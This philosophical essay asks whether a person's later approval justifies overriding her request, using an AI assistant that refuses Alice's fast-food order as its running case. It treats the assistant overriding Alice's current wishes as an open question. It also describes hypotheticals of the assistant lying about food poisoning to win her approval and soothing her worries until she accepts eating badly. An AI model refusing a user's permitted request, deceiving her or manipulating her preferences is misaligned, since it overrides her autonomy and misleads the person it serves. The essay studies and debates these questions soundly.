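# Later endorsement as a justification for overriding a person's request, and how changing their preferences corrupts it

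## Overriding a request and the test of later approval

People sometimes help others by going against what they ask for. A friend keeps the car keys from someone who has been drinking, or a doctor puts off a treatment that a patient demands. One proposal in moral philosophy is that such an act is justified if the person later approves of it. The proposal began with parents and children, but it now also bears on the design of AI assistants, which receive some instructions that look bad for the person giving them.

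Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard all that and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the assistant should respect her original preference or the autonomy of "current Alice". In an extension of the story that is not in the paper, the assistant refuses the order on Monday evening, Alice is annoyed, and on Friday she says that it did the right thing. Does her later approval justify the refusal?

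### Overrides, paternalism and preferences

The refusal is an override because the assistant acts against Alice's stated request to serve her interests. Delaying the order until morning or sending a salad instead would also be overrides. Declining because the restaurant has closed would not be an override in this sense, because the assistant would not be doing it for Alice's benefit.

Most philosophy on the subject discusses it as paternalism, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions. The act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy; it lacks their consent; and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Alice's assistant meets the last condition. The first is less clear. If she can pick up her phone and order the burger herself, the refusal delays her by a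 minute and perhaps doesn't limit her liberty at all. (The same doubt arises in the encyclopedia's example of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal.) The doubt mostly goes away if the assistant controls her payments. The consent condition is also unclear, because Alice did once ask for exactly this refusal.

*Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) discusses a real case much like Alice's. Before a canyon swing, a woman named Jessica told her boyfriend that he needed to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and once back on the ground she was glad he had. Sun holds that he wronged her, because her refusal at the edge revoked the permission. The argument covers only permission to touch or control someone's body, so it doesn't settle what software should do about a food order. But it does separate two justifications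 that are both present in Alice's case, her earlier request and her later approval. Judging the later approval by itself requires a case in which Alice never gave the first instruction.

Philosophers also divide paternalism by how voluntary the person's choice was. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as allowing interference only where the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and must let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him even then. If Alice placed her order half asleep, soft paternalism may justify the refusal whatever she says on Friday. If she knew what she was doing, only hard paternalism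 could justify it, and that is when a defender of the refusal most needs her later approval.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only with the means a person chooses, from strong paternalism, which may also interfere with her ends. If Alice still wants to be healthy but believes that fried chicken is harmless, a weak paternalist may correct her, because she has chosen a bad means to her own end. Only a strong paternalist would interfere if she had decided that good fries are worth a shorter life.

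This second Alice has changed her preferences, meaning that she now ranks some things differently. Preference change is now its own topic in decision theory. *Preference Change*, by Strohmaier and Messerli, surveys it along with the problem of how to choose when one's preferences might shift. An observer would find it hard to tell whether Alice's new order comes from a new ranking, a new belief about what burgers do to her, or a bad day at work. Carroll and colleagues include all of these in a person's cognitive state, θ, and write R_θ for the reward function that scores events as the person in that state would. With invented numbers, the same refusal might score −5 under R_Monday and +5 under R_Friday. We can't use the notation to decide which score should count, because that is a moral question.

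Preferences also differ from interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, few people think that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference. An override depends on this difference, because the assistant acts against what Alice wants now for the sake of what is good for her.

### The test and what it leaves open

Under the test of later approval, overriding a person's request at time t is justified if the person endorses the override at some later time T. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, credits the underlying idea to a 1972 paper by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who described parental paternalism as a kind of wager on what the child will come to see. Applying the test requires first deciding several things that it does not specify.

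The test of later approval doesn't settle when the person's approval counts. Suppose Alice approves of the override on Friday, resents it at a birthday party on Sunday, and approves again ten years later after a heart scare. Tziporah Kasachkoff, a critic whom Chwang quotes, asks what to make of people who become grateful for an act of paternalism and then regret it after their values change again. Using the first moment after the override would be simple, but on Monday night Alice is hungry and cross. Chwang replies that people also waver before an act, so relying on advance consent raises the same problem. A drunken yes just before the act may weigh less than a sober no from the day before. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't solve the problem. Chwang also reports Joel Feinberg's suggestion to go by the decision the person made most voluntarily, which requires the helper to work out when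 Alice was thinking most clearly.

Alice must also know about the override to endorse it. If the assistant had lied on Monday and told her that the restaurant was closed, she could be delighted with her week without knowing there was an override to endorse. But knowing about the override is not enough to make her approval a justification. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a drug that would lead its user to make terrible, seriously harmful choices while keeping the user happy with them and glad to have taken it. Harman also imagines an expedition on which misleading evidence will convince the traveller of having made an important discovery, well worth the expense. In both cases the person can predict being glad, but that is not a reason to go ahead.

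The word "endorse" causes the most trouble because it covers several attitudes, and a person can have one without the others. Chwang describes consent as an attitude of not minding, in which a person gives up the right to press charges or demand compensation. This requires no enthusiasm. For example, a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards, and Chwang agreed despite having no wish to see it cited. Gratitude and approval do involve wanting the thing to have happened, but a person who feels them can still have a complaint. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, you can be glad of the prank and still demand that the prankster pay for the bag.

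Being glad of what a helper did is different from judging that the helper acted rightly. Sun imagines a patient who agrees to have a broken nose repaired but expressly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves the result. The patient is glad in Harman's sense, because he prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him, and that seems right.

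Silence is at the bottom of the scale. Alice may say nothing on Friday because she has forgotten the matter or thinks complaining to software is pointless. Chwang notes that having no attitude differs from not minding.

Alice's later approval can take three forms, which support different conclusions. If she consents after the fact, she can no longer complain about the refusal. If she is glad, that is some evidence of how the week went for her. Only a judgement that the refusal was right is directly about what the assistant did, and she could be mistaken about that. It helps to use "later endorsement" for her approval in general, and "subsequent consent" for the narrower case in which she gives up her complaint.

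### Actual and hypothetical endorsement

So far, Alice has actually given her endorsement. Many philosophers prefer to ask about hypothetical endorsement, which is what she would approve of under better conditions, such as full information, whether or not she ever says so. The contractualist view of paternalism is closely related. It holds that an interference is justified if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. For instance, we might all agree to short-term interventions against suicide because we know that we are prone to depression.

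The two kinds of endorsement can agree or conflict, which gives four versions of Alice's Friday:

| | She would endorse the refusal if informed | She would not endorse the refusal if informed |
|---|---|---|
| She does endorse it | Endorses, and would if informed. Alice knows what the assistant did and why, has seen her latest blood results, and approves. | Endorses but would not if informed. Alice approves because the assistant told her that the restaurant had poisoned several customers. It made the story up. |
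| She does not endorse it | Would endorse but never does. Alice believes that the assistant refused in order to save its maker money. She never learns the real reason, and stays angry. | Neither endorses nor would. The food was for a visiting nephew. Alice is annoyed, and the facts only give her more cause. |

Cases where actual and hypothetical endorsement agree don't challenge either view, but the poisoning story is a problem for someone who counts only actual endorsement. They must either accept an approval won with a lie or require that the approval be informed, and that requirement already relies partly on hypothetical endorsement. The case of angry Alice is just as awkward for someone who counts hypothetical endorsement, because they must tell a woman who objects, and goes on objecting, that in the relevant sense she agrees.

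"Informed" approval also has to involve sound judgement, because the user of Harman's drug might know every fact and still be glad. Somebody then has to decide what counts as sound judgement.

Even the most favourable of the four cases has a weakness. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) imagines Mary, whose health insurance starts her on a cheap Bronze plan, which she prefers. Had it started her on the more expensive and more comprehensive Gold plan, she would have preferred Gold. If Alice is like Mary, she would approve on Friday of the assistant refusing her a burger, and would approve equally if it had sent sushi instead, so her endorsement cannot help the assistant choose between the two. Sunstein concludes that such cases require some direct comparison of welfare, though the person's later judgement still rules out anything she would have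 disliked.

### The constitutive and evidential readings

Suppose Alice's approval on Friday is sincere and well informed, and her views are settled. Her approval might bear on Monday's refusal in either of two ways. On the constitutive reading, the approval itself makes the refusal justified. On the evidential reading, it is a sign that the refusal was already justified for another reason, most likely that it left her better off.

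*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) is closer to the constitutive side. It bases its condition for justified paternalism, which is meant to be both necessary and sufficient, on actual consent. Sunstein is clearly on the evidential side. He treats welfare as the "lodestar" and people's own judgements as a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge has increased it.

The two readings differ if Alice dies on Wednesday. On a strict constitutive reading that counts only approval actually given, nothing now justifies the refusal. On the evidential reading, her death removes the evidence but doesn't change whether the refusal was right. The readings also differ if she lives and condemns what the assistant did. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on Mill that uses "weak" for interference with impaired decisions (roughly the soft paternalism described above), considers the case where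 the man at the unsafe bridge condemns his rescuers. His protest makes any further interference wrong, but it doesn't make the first interference wrong as long as the rescuers didn't know he would object.

That is a good argument against treating later approval as necessary. The test as stated claims only that approval is enough, and Sun's patient with the handsome nose is the better counterexample to that claim. Sun concludes that whether a surgeon operated with a patient's consent cannot depend on how the patient feels about it later. If that is right, it is a problem for the constitutive reading, at least where endorsement is supposed to work as consent.

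The case is consistent with the evidential reading, since the patient's delight is decent evidence that he is better off. But he had refused the work, and being better off doesn't obviously justify doing it anyway. Anyone who reads later approval as evidence still has to say what it is evidence of, and whether a gain in welfare is enough to justify an override. The answer partly depends on what welfare includes. If a person's good includes making their own decisions, as the encyclopedia points out, then whether an override leaves them better off is partly a moral question.

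### Why the test attracts people

A helper who overrides a request needs some standard of what is good for the other person, and the easiest one to use is the helper's own. Relying on the person's later endorsement seems to let the helper act in their interests without imposing that standard. Thaler and Sunstein's stated aim for nudges, to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", is appealing for the same reason. Both accept that nudging is mildly paternalistic, and Sunstein uses the phrase to limit what a paternalist may do, not to answer the charge of paternalism. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which finds a better route than the driver would but leaves the choice of destination to the driver.

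In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively help people flourish, but worry that such a system could push users towards a narrow set of values and justify this as benevolent. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Alice's original instruction is consented guidance. If she had never given it, she would have authorized nothing, and the test of later approval would offer a way to get her authorization afterwards.

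Later approval also appeals because by Friday Alice has seen how the week turned out, which nobody knew on Monday. Carroll and colleagues say the motive for judging a course of events by a person's final preferences is that people generally refine their wants and evaluations over time. They call this intuition "potentially flawed" because it ignores what shaped those preferences. In their continuation of the story, the assistant soothes Alice's worries about her health until she is truly satisfied with eating badly.

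## The view that later consent makes an override permissible

The most direct way to use Alice's approval on Friday to justify the assistant's refusal is to treat it as consent. Consent given beforehand can change what other people may do. For example, a dentist who drills your tooth is assaulting you unless you gave permission. Some philosophers think that consent given afterwards can have the same effect. If they are right, and Alice consents on Friday, the assistant was permitted to refuse her order on Monday even though she objected at the time.

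This view attracts people who dislike paternalism. Some interventions, such as emergency research on unconscious patients, seem right although nobody agreed to them in advance. Chwang prefers not to justify these by the patient's welfare, which is paternalism, or by what the patient would have agreed to, and regards both as less reputable than actual consent. Chwang's 2003 dissertation, *The Duty Against Paternalism*, holds that we protect a person's freedom by intervening only with her consent. Someone who believes this but still wants to pull strangers out of danger needs consent given afterward to count.

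### Dworkin's wager and Carter's condition

In 1972, Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restriction of a child as a wager that the child will one day recognize the restriction as wise. He emphasized what the child "will come to welcome", which he called "future-oriented consent", and presented this as a limit on parental power. A mother may impose only what she can expect her son to come to accept, not everything she thinks good for him, though he bears the consequences if she is wrong.

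In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak tests the idea with four-year-old Billy, who eats only his ice cream and leaves his vegetables. His father decides to withhold the ice cream until the vegetables are gone, and most people will think the father is right. Husak objects that a wager on Billy's later consent gives the father no guidance at dinner, because Billy may not reach a verdict for twenty years. If a bus kills Billy next month, the father has lost his wager, but we wouldn't conclude that he should have let the boy skip his vegetables. Husak's explanation of why the father is right doesn't rely on consent. The restriction is small, health is clearly valuable, withholding ice cream will probably work, a four-year-old is a poor judge of his diet, and a father is the right person to step in. Anyone who cites an acceptable override as evidence that later consent justifies overrides has to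 show that considerations like these don't already explain why it is acceptable.

Rosemary Carter extended the idea to adults and treated paternalism as a problem about rights. On Carter's account, coercing someone for her own good appears to violate her right to non-interference. But people can give up a right by consenting, and then the interference no longer violates it. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reproduces the clauses in which Carter sets out how this can happen:

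1. Before the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
2. After the interference, the person either (i) explicitly consents to it or (ii) is disposed to consent, whether on request or on receiving "a relevant piece of information".

With some restrictions, Carter holds that either clause is enough and that paternalism is never justified without one of them.

Alice's original instruction to refuse unhealthy food would satisfy the first clause. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, objects to that clause with a very similar case. A dieter asks her friend to stop her gorging at a feast. At the feast, she reconsiders and sincerely decides that dieting was never right for her. Phipps-Morgan thinks that the friend should respect her present choice, and that Carter gives no reason why the earlier one should bind her.

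Alice need not say anything on Friday to satisfy the second clause, as long as she would consent if the assistant asked her or showed her the latest blood results. If she dies on Saturday before anyone has asked, the refusal is still justified. This moves Carter partway towards hypothetical consent, but his view still depends on what the real Alice would accept given one more fact, not on what a perfectly rational version of her would accept.

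Carter also excludes consent that the helper has manufactured. In *A justification of paternalism*, the master's thesis that preceded the article, Carter (1974) says that consent is not sufficient if someone gains it by "warping" the subject's preferences, or if it depends on missing information or a logical error. According to Phipps-Morgan, the article likewise bars the helper from securing consent by brainwashing, distorting the person's desires or beliefs, or withholding relevant information. An assistant that wins Alice's approval with an invented story about food poisoning therefore fails Carter's test.

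How much else the restriction rules out is less clear. In Phipps-Morgan's wording, the interference itself must not cause the later consent. Taken literally, that would exclude Billy's case, since he may approve of vegetables at thirty because his father made him eat them at four. "Warping" is a narrower term, but using it requires a way to tell a warped preference from an educated one.

Even with the restriction, Carter's condition justifies too many overrides. Sun's patient wakes up with the cosmetic surgery he had refused and says he would have consented if he had known how his nose would look. His response fits the second clause almost perfectly. Nobody has warped his preferences, he has all the relevant information, and he has made no logical mistake. Carter therefore seems committed to saying that the surgeon was justified.

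### Consent without gratitude

By 2009 most philosophers had abandoned subsequent consent as a justification. Chwang defends it by treating consent as not minding, and argues that consent given beforehand involves nothing more. Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant. One of them would most like to insist on her favourite and get it. Her second choice is to give way, and her last is to insist, lose the argument and eat alone. She gives way because she doesn't want to risk eating alone. She has consented to her friend's restaurant while still preferring her own, so consenting to something does not require wanting it.

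In the rest of the defence, Chwang responds to each objection to subsequent consent by looking for the same difficulty in prior consent. Chwang argues that since nobody gives up prior consent because of that difficulty, nobody should give up subsequent consent because of it either.

The account of consent is enough to answer one well-known counterexample, which Chwang takes from a later book by Van De Veer. A gang of thugs knocks you out, so you miss a flight, and the plane explodes and kills everyone on board. You are very glad you missed it, but the thugs still wronged you. Chwang agrees, and says that here, as in the case of the bag and the scorpion, being glad about what someone did is not the same as consenting to it. This reply to Van De Veer succeeds, because his example works only against someone who equates consent with gratitude.

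The example is harder to answer if you are so relieved that you drop the matter and truly don't mind. You would then have consented in Chwang's sense, so knocking you out would have been permissible, which is hard to believe. Chwang could answer that the thugs had no reason to expect your consent, but then permissibility would depend on their expectation rather than your consent.

Husak describes a nonviolent case. A man's wife leaves him, and he later marries someone he adores even more and realizes that his first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depends on whether he consented to the separation, his first wife can't claim that he has now consented. Chwang can again reply that welcoming something is not consenting to it, but the first wife's claim would be no better if the man also bore her no grudge.

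Separating consent from gratitude also gives up part of what made Dworkin's idea appealing. Dworkin's parent hopes that the child will see the point of the restriction, while Chwang asks only that the child let the matter drop. If Alice says on Friday that the assistant was wrong but she can't be bothered to complain, she may well have consented in Chwang's sense.

### Whether anyone can consent to the past

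The philosopher Peter Gardner objected in 1983 that consent, like permission, applies to the present or the future. Van De Veer had already made the point in Carter's language of rights. A person who can give up a right presumably has it until she gives it up, so Alice still had hers on Monday. Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how giving up a right could remove it at an earlier time, and wondered whether this required a later event to cause an earlier one.

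Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about not minding something after it has happened. That is true, but it answers only half of the objection. A lender can write off a loan in June only because the borrower owed the money in May. Likewise, Alice can end her complaint by deciding on Friday not to hold the refusal against the assistant, but that doesn't mean she never had one. Chwang tentatively suggests that this attitude might be a kind of forgiveness, and forgiveness is normally for a wrong.

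Chwang also compares the helper's position with a bank loan. You have the power to get a loan today because you will later pay it back with interest. But a customer who unexpectedly defaults still got the loan properly if the bank had good reason to trust her. Chwang accepts in a note that, on one way of judging these things, the loan officer's expectation of repayment justifies the loan.

Sun changes the story of the unwanted nose surgery to fit Chwang's definition. The patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and his anger fades over a few years until he no longer minds. On Chwang's account, the surgeon did nothing wrong. Sun finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, because the patient's getting over the operation doesn't make it permissible. Subsequent consent makes sense as a way of giving up a complaint, but Chwang hasn't shown that it can also permit something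 already done.

### Accidents and rosy memories

Van De Veer's later book also includes the objection that Alice might die on Wednesday. It would be strange if the rightness of Monday's refusal depended on whether a car hit her.

Chwang answers that an act can be judged by what actually happens or by what the agent could reasonably expect. Someone who saves a drowning child who grows up to be another Hitler acted wrongly by the first standard and rightly by the second. The same standards apply when a patient refuses an operation but a meddler tricks the surgeon into thinking the patient agreed. Judged by the facts, the surgeon operated without consent, so bad luck can defeat prior consent too. Judged by reasonable expectation, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did a helper who had excellent grounds for expecting Alice's consent before the car hit her. Chwang objects that critics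 judge subsequent consent by the facts and prior consent by expectations.

Requiring only a justified expectation of later consent is a good reply to the worry about chance. It also answers Husak's complaint that Billy's father has no guidance at dinner, since he can act on what he expects Billy to think later. But as Chwang acknowledges, moral authority then comes from the justified expectation of consent rather than from consent itself. Suppose an assistant overrides ten people, is rightly 90 per cent sure in each case that the person will consent, and is wrong about one of them. Under this standard all ten overrides were permissible, including the one imposed on a person who never consented, which would have been wrong if actual consent were required.

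The two helpers' mistakes also differ somewhat. The surgeon was wrong about something that had already happened and could have gone back to ask the patient, whereas nobody can ask Alice on Monday what she will think on Friday. Carter suggests considering whether the act fits the person's permanent aims and preferences. Phipps-Morgan replies that even settled aims can change, but a person can tell us directly what she is choosing now.

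Gardner had a different worry, that adults remember their childhood too fondly and some dismiss their own sufferings at school as unimportant, so they may excuse treatment that was bad for them. Chwang replies that people are also prone to wishful thinking about the future, and can discount future pain as easily as past pain. Both distortions are reasons to distrust badly informed consent, whether a person gives it before or after the treatment. This reply succeeds. Even if nostalgia were more common than wishful thinking, the sensible response would be to correct the person's memory, which Alice's assistant could do by showing her what she wrote on Monday.

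### Sexual assault and present refusals

The most serious objection concerns a man whom Chwang calls Don Juan. Women refuse him, and he has sex with them anyway, with good reason to believe that they will change their attitude afterwards. This is rape, whatever they think later.

Chwang first replies that readers imagine the women welcoming the act afterwards, which would not be consent. If a woman never welcomed it but later did not mind, Chwang says, Don Juan was "arguably" permitted to do it. This reply fails because a woman may have any number of reasons for no longer wanting to hold a rape against the man who committed it, and none of them makes the rape permissible, so an account of consent that implies otherwise is flawed.

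The second reply is better. Chwang grants that Don Juan acts wrongly and asks why. If a woman consented yesterday but refuses now, going ahead would still be rape, yet nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. Chwang infers that sex has special rules, under which a refusal typically outweighs consent given at another time. By contrast, if Chwang signs a contract to sell a collection of Beatles albums for $50 tomorrow and then refuses to sell, that refusal deserves less protection.

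Chwang is right that a present refusal can defeat both earlier and later consent, but the explanation doesn't seem to have much to do with sex. *Fickle consent* (Dougherty 2013) gives two everyday examples. Alfred arranges for a friend to pierce his ear and then calls it off. He always loses his nerve and regains it afterwards, so the friend knows that Alfred will later say the piercing would have been fine. Bethany lets a neighbour take a shortcut across her lawn, then withdraws the offer because she wrongly believes that the neighbour stole her garden gnome. The neighbour can prove who the real thief is, and so knows that Bethany will later say the shortcut would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce the ear or cross the lawn.

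Dougherty concludes that, outside binding contracts, a present refusal takes priority over earlier consent if the person is in a suitable state of mind. He takes no position on whether consent can come after the act, but invites those who think it can to extend the rule to later consent. The exception for contracts also explains Chwang's example of the Beatles albums.

The case of Alfred and Bethany is a stronger objection to Chwang's position than the case of Don Juan. If present refusals had priority over later consent only in sexual matters, later consent could still justify a wide range of other overrides. But if they have priority even when only a lawn is at stake, later consent can matter only where the person is not refusing at the time or is in no state to refuse. Dougherty allows that other considerations, such as welfare, may outweigh a refusal, but then those considerations justify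 the override and the later consent adds nothing.

Dougherty's rule is about touching people and using their property, so an assistant has more latitude when it only refuses to help. A friend who won't fetch Alice a burger doesn't need her permission to stay at home. But an assistant that blocks a payment from Alice's account is more like the neighbour on Bethany's lawn.

### Before the act and after it

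Chwang's strategy assumes that timing makes no moral difference in itself. Davis (2004), *Precedent autonomy and subsequent consent*, offers some support for this. Honouring a living will means treating a patient according to preferences that she once had and can no longer understand. So respecting someone's autonomy does not always mean respecting her current preferences, and Davis thinks this helps the case for respecting preferences she has yet to form. But a living will typically takes effect when the patient has lost the ability to decide, and Alice still has that ability on Monday.

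When a person can still decide for herself, the timing of the question matters because her refusal can prevent an override only if she is asked beforehand. If the assistant asks Alice before cancelling her burger order, she can say no and get her burger, but if it cancels the order and asks her on Friday, she can only complain. Similarly, if a hospital never asked patients anything before surgery but recorded afterwards whether they minded, the patients would have no control over what the surgeons did, even if nearly all of them said they didn't mind.

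How much the loss of control matters depends on why consent matters. In *It's Good to be Autonomous*, Witmer-Rich (2011) contrasts several answers from the theory of criminal law. For Mill, consent matters because individuals are the best judges of their own interests. On that view, a later verdict might be better than an earlier one, since Alice knows more on Friday. For Joel Feinberg, consent matters because each person is sovereign over her own life. If so, what matters is who made the decision on Monday, and it was the assistant.

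Dougherty argues, without relying on sovereignty, that a rule giving priority to present refusals serves people's interests better than the alternatives. The rule lets them change their minds as they learn more and protects them from rash commitments. It is also easy to follow, because a helper can usually ask. Memories of what someone agreed to last week are less reliable than asking, and predictions of what she will agree to next week are often less reliable still.

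A helper who predicted people's reactions very well would weaken the last of these reasons. But Sun's cosmetic surgeon already predicts very well what patients will like, and still seems to act wrongly. Sun also points out that operating on someone who has not consented, which violates her autonomy, is a worse mistake than failing to operate on someone who has. That is a reason to set a high standard for accepting a yes and a low one for accepting a no. A prediction that someone who is saying no now will say yes later falls far short of the high standard.

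### Mill's bridge

The case for later consent is strongest when there is no chance to ask. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and an officer who has no time to warn him may seize him and turn him back. Chwang thinks subsequent consent explains this rather well. The officer can be almost certain that the man won't mind once he hears about the bridge. Holding him back also doesn't affect his ability to reason, so he can still decide for himself whether he minds. He hasn't refused to be stopped, so Dougherty's rule doesn't forbid stopping him, and if the officer is wrong, the man has lost only a minute or two.

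Mill explained the example without appealing to later consent. He wrote that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and that the man does not desire to fall into the river. As long as the man is ignorant of the danger, both explanations lead to the same verdict. But suppose he knows the planks are rotten and wants to cross anyway for the thrill. The officer has known him for years and is sure that he will have calmed down by spring and won't mind having been stopped. On Chwang's explanation, that prediction still gives the officer a ground for holding on to him, but on Mill's he has none. Anyone who thinks the officer should let go in this case is giving more weight to what the man says on the bridge than to what he will say in spring.

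In the original example, the officer's confidence about the man's later reaction is useful mainly because it shows what he wants now. That is still useful when a helper can't ask. Suppose Alice orders a salad for the evening and boards a flight, and the restaurant then announces that its lettuce is contaminated. The assistant can't reach her, so it cancels the order. It has good reason to expect that she won't mind, and nothing she has said suggests that she would want the salad anyway. On Monday, by contrast, the assistant could have asked her, and she had already told it what she wanted.

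## The view that hypothetical endorsement is what counts

When the assistant cancels Alice's contaminated salad while she is on a plane, it relies on what she would say if she knew about the lettuce. Some philosophers think such hypothetical answers can justify overriding people's requests in many more cases. On their view, Monday's refusal was right if Alice would endorse it when well informed and thinking clearly, and what she actually says on Friday is at most evidence of whether she would.

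The view is attractive because people's actual approval can be unreliable. Alice might approve because she believes the invented story about food poisoning, or because the assistant controls her payments and she doesn't want trouble with it. Asking what she would say without the lie or the pressure seems to give a sensible result in both cases. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts from the observation that consent is extremely important but often suspicious. Appealing to hypothetical endorsement is meant to respect the importance of consent while avoiding what makes it suspicious.

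### Whose standards the answer reflects

What Alice would endorse depends on what we imagine her to be like, and one option is to imagine her as an expert on her own good. In Phipps-Morgan's summary, the philosopher Danny Scoccia justifies some paternalism by hypothetical consent, which he bases on what would maximize the person's welfare. If a Jehovah's Witness refuses a life-saving blood transfusion, whether she would consent in this sense depends on whether dying for her faith could be better for her than living without it. A doctor who has answered that question has little need to ask about consent as well.

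Phipps-Morgan finds that hypothetical consent does little to justify paternalism. She also rejects a related idea, which Joel Feinberg attributes to John Rawls, that people act autonomously only if they follow principles that rational people would agree to in suitable circumstances. This would mean that nobody could be both selfish and autonomous. Phipps-Morgan replies that someone who has thought about her values and acts on them is autonomous even if a perfect reasoner would have acted differently.

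A second option is to use the person's own standards. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, compares two patients. The first is a Jehovah's Witness whose physician gives him blood against his will because their society thinks his religious beliefs are mistaken. The second, Mr. R., asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator a few days after a riding accident paralyses him from the neck down. He is fully competent, but two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life. An intern who wants to refuse the request can appeal to values Mr. R. has long lived by.

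Ben-Moshe calls the treatment of the Witness external paternalism and the treatment of Mr. R. internal paternalism. Both replace the patient's judgement, but Ben-Moshe explains in a note that the external paternalist substitutes someone else's, while the internal paternalist substitutes the judgement the patient himself would make under suitable conditions. That makes internal paternalism easier to justify.

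The suitable conditions can be defined by Mr. R.'s "true self" or by his "ideal self". His true self consists of his firmest and most central judgements, and most of the evidence for it is in his past. His ideal self is who he would be now if he had a better imagination or more consistent values. If he wants to die this week but also says that nothing matters more to him than seeing his son get married next year, his ideal self would have to resolve the conflict. The two selves can disagree, since a person might give up their deepest convictions if they had a better imagination.

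Ben-Moshe adds that paternalism is easier to justify if the patient could come to accept the standard by deliberating, and not only through a blow on the head or some non-rational conversion. If Mr. R. talks things through over an extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. Continuing to insist that his true self disagrees may be "mere bluff". When that point arrives depends on his psychology and situation, so this limit on the intern is vague, but it lets the patient prove the intern wrong.

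### Whether hypothetical consent is consent

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who described paternalism as a wager). Criticizing Rawls, he wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a pale form of one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, applies the remark to consent. Consent is a power, and a power has no effect until it is used. If you take my car without asking, it doesn't help that I would have said yes in a better mood. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions. Husak agrees that hypothetical consent isn't actual consent, though he also thinks actual consent is irrelevant to whether paternalism is justified.

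Judith Jarvis Thomson pressed a different objection, that hypothetical consent does no work. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a transfusion. She would consent if she were awake, because she wants to live and cares about her family. But those are already good reasons to give her the blood. Enoch sets the argument out in steps:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent.
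2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the first four steps for the sake of argument and rejects the fifth. Biologists can explain something about an organism by citing a substance's solubility in water, even though that solubility depends on the substance's physical structure. If several structures would make it equally soluble, solubility is the better explanation. Similarly, the patient might want to live because she loves her children, fears death or wants to finish her philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead whatever her reason, what matters is that she would say yes.

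This works well when the condition is that the patient is awake, or that the man at Mill's bridge knows about the planks. As Enoch admits, it works less well when the condition is that the person is rational, because asking what a rational person would agree to is close to asking what there is good reason to do. Scoccia's version, at least in Phipps-Morgan's summary, has the same problem. If the helper infers the consent from the person's welfare, Thomson can say that the real justification is welfare.

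A defender of the view can also concede both objections and claim, more modestly, that even if hypothetical consent can't give permission, it can be evidence of what respects the person. In an example Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch, you gently touch a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop. He would surely agree to it, and perhaps that is only a sign that it is all right. Similarly, in the case of the contaminated salad, the assistant needn't claim that Alice consented from the plane, only that cancelling the order fits what she cares about. Enoch thinks that if hypothetical consent is evidence of anything, it must be evidence of a person's deep commitments.

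### Deep commitments and the last word

Enoch argues that hypothetical consent is more than evidence, using the example of five patients who need blood. Two are conscious and refuse it, one because he is a Christian Scientist with religious objections and the other because he is terrified of needles. Two more are like them but unconscious, and would refuse if they were awake. The fifth is unconscious and would happily accept. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious one who fears needles. The other three cases are harder, but it is clearly worse to give blood to a Christian Scientist than to someone merely afraid of needles.

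Giving the Christian Scientist a transfusion seems worse than giving one to the man with the phobia, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why. Both are unconscious, and neither would consent if awake. Asking what they would want if they were rational doesn't separate them, since we can suppose that reason would cure both the phobia and the faith. Later approval doesn't separate them either. A Christian Scientist might believe that she must not accept blood without believing that it is bad to have received it, so she might be perfectly happy afterwards. If Enoch is right that giving her the transfusion is still worse, her later endorsement doesn't account for something important about how the doctors treated her.

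Enoch's explanation is that her faith is part of who she is. She wants to have it and act on it, whereas the man with the phobia would probably be glad to lose his. Hypothetical consent therefore matters when the conditions bring out commitments a person identifies with and filter out desires she feels alienated from. Enoch calls this concern nonalienation.

What a person would say can also differ from what she is deeply committed to. Enoch imagines a weak-willed Christian Scientist, as devout as the others, who would ask for a blood transfusion if he faced death. If he is awake and asks, it seems clear that doctors should give him one. If he is unconscious, Enoch doesn't know what they should do. Alice may be similarly weak-willed, committed to her health but ready to ask for a burger when she is hungry. A helper who follows her commitments will refuse to order it, while a helper who goes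 by what she would say the next time she is hungry will order it.

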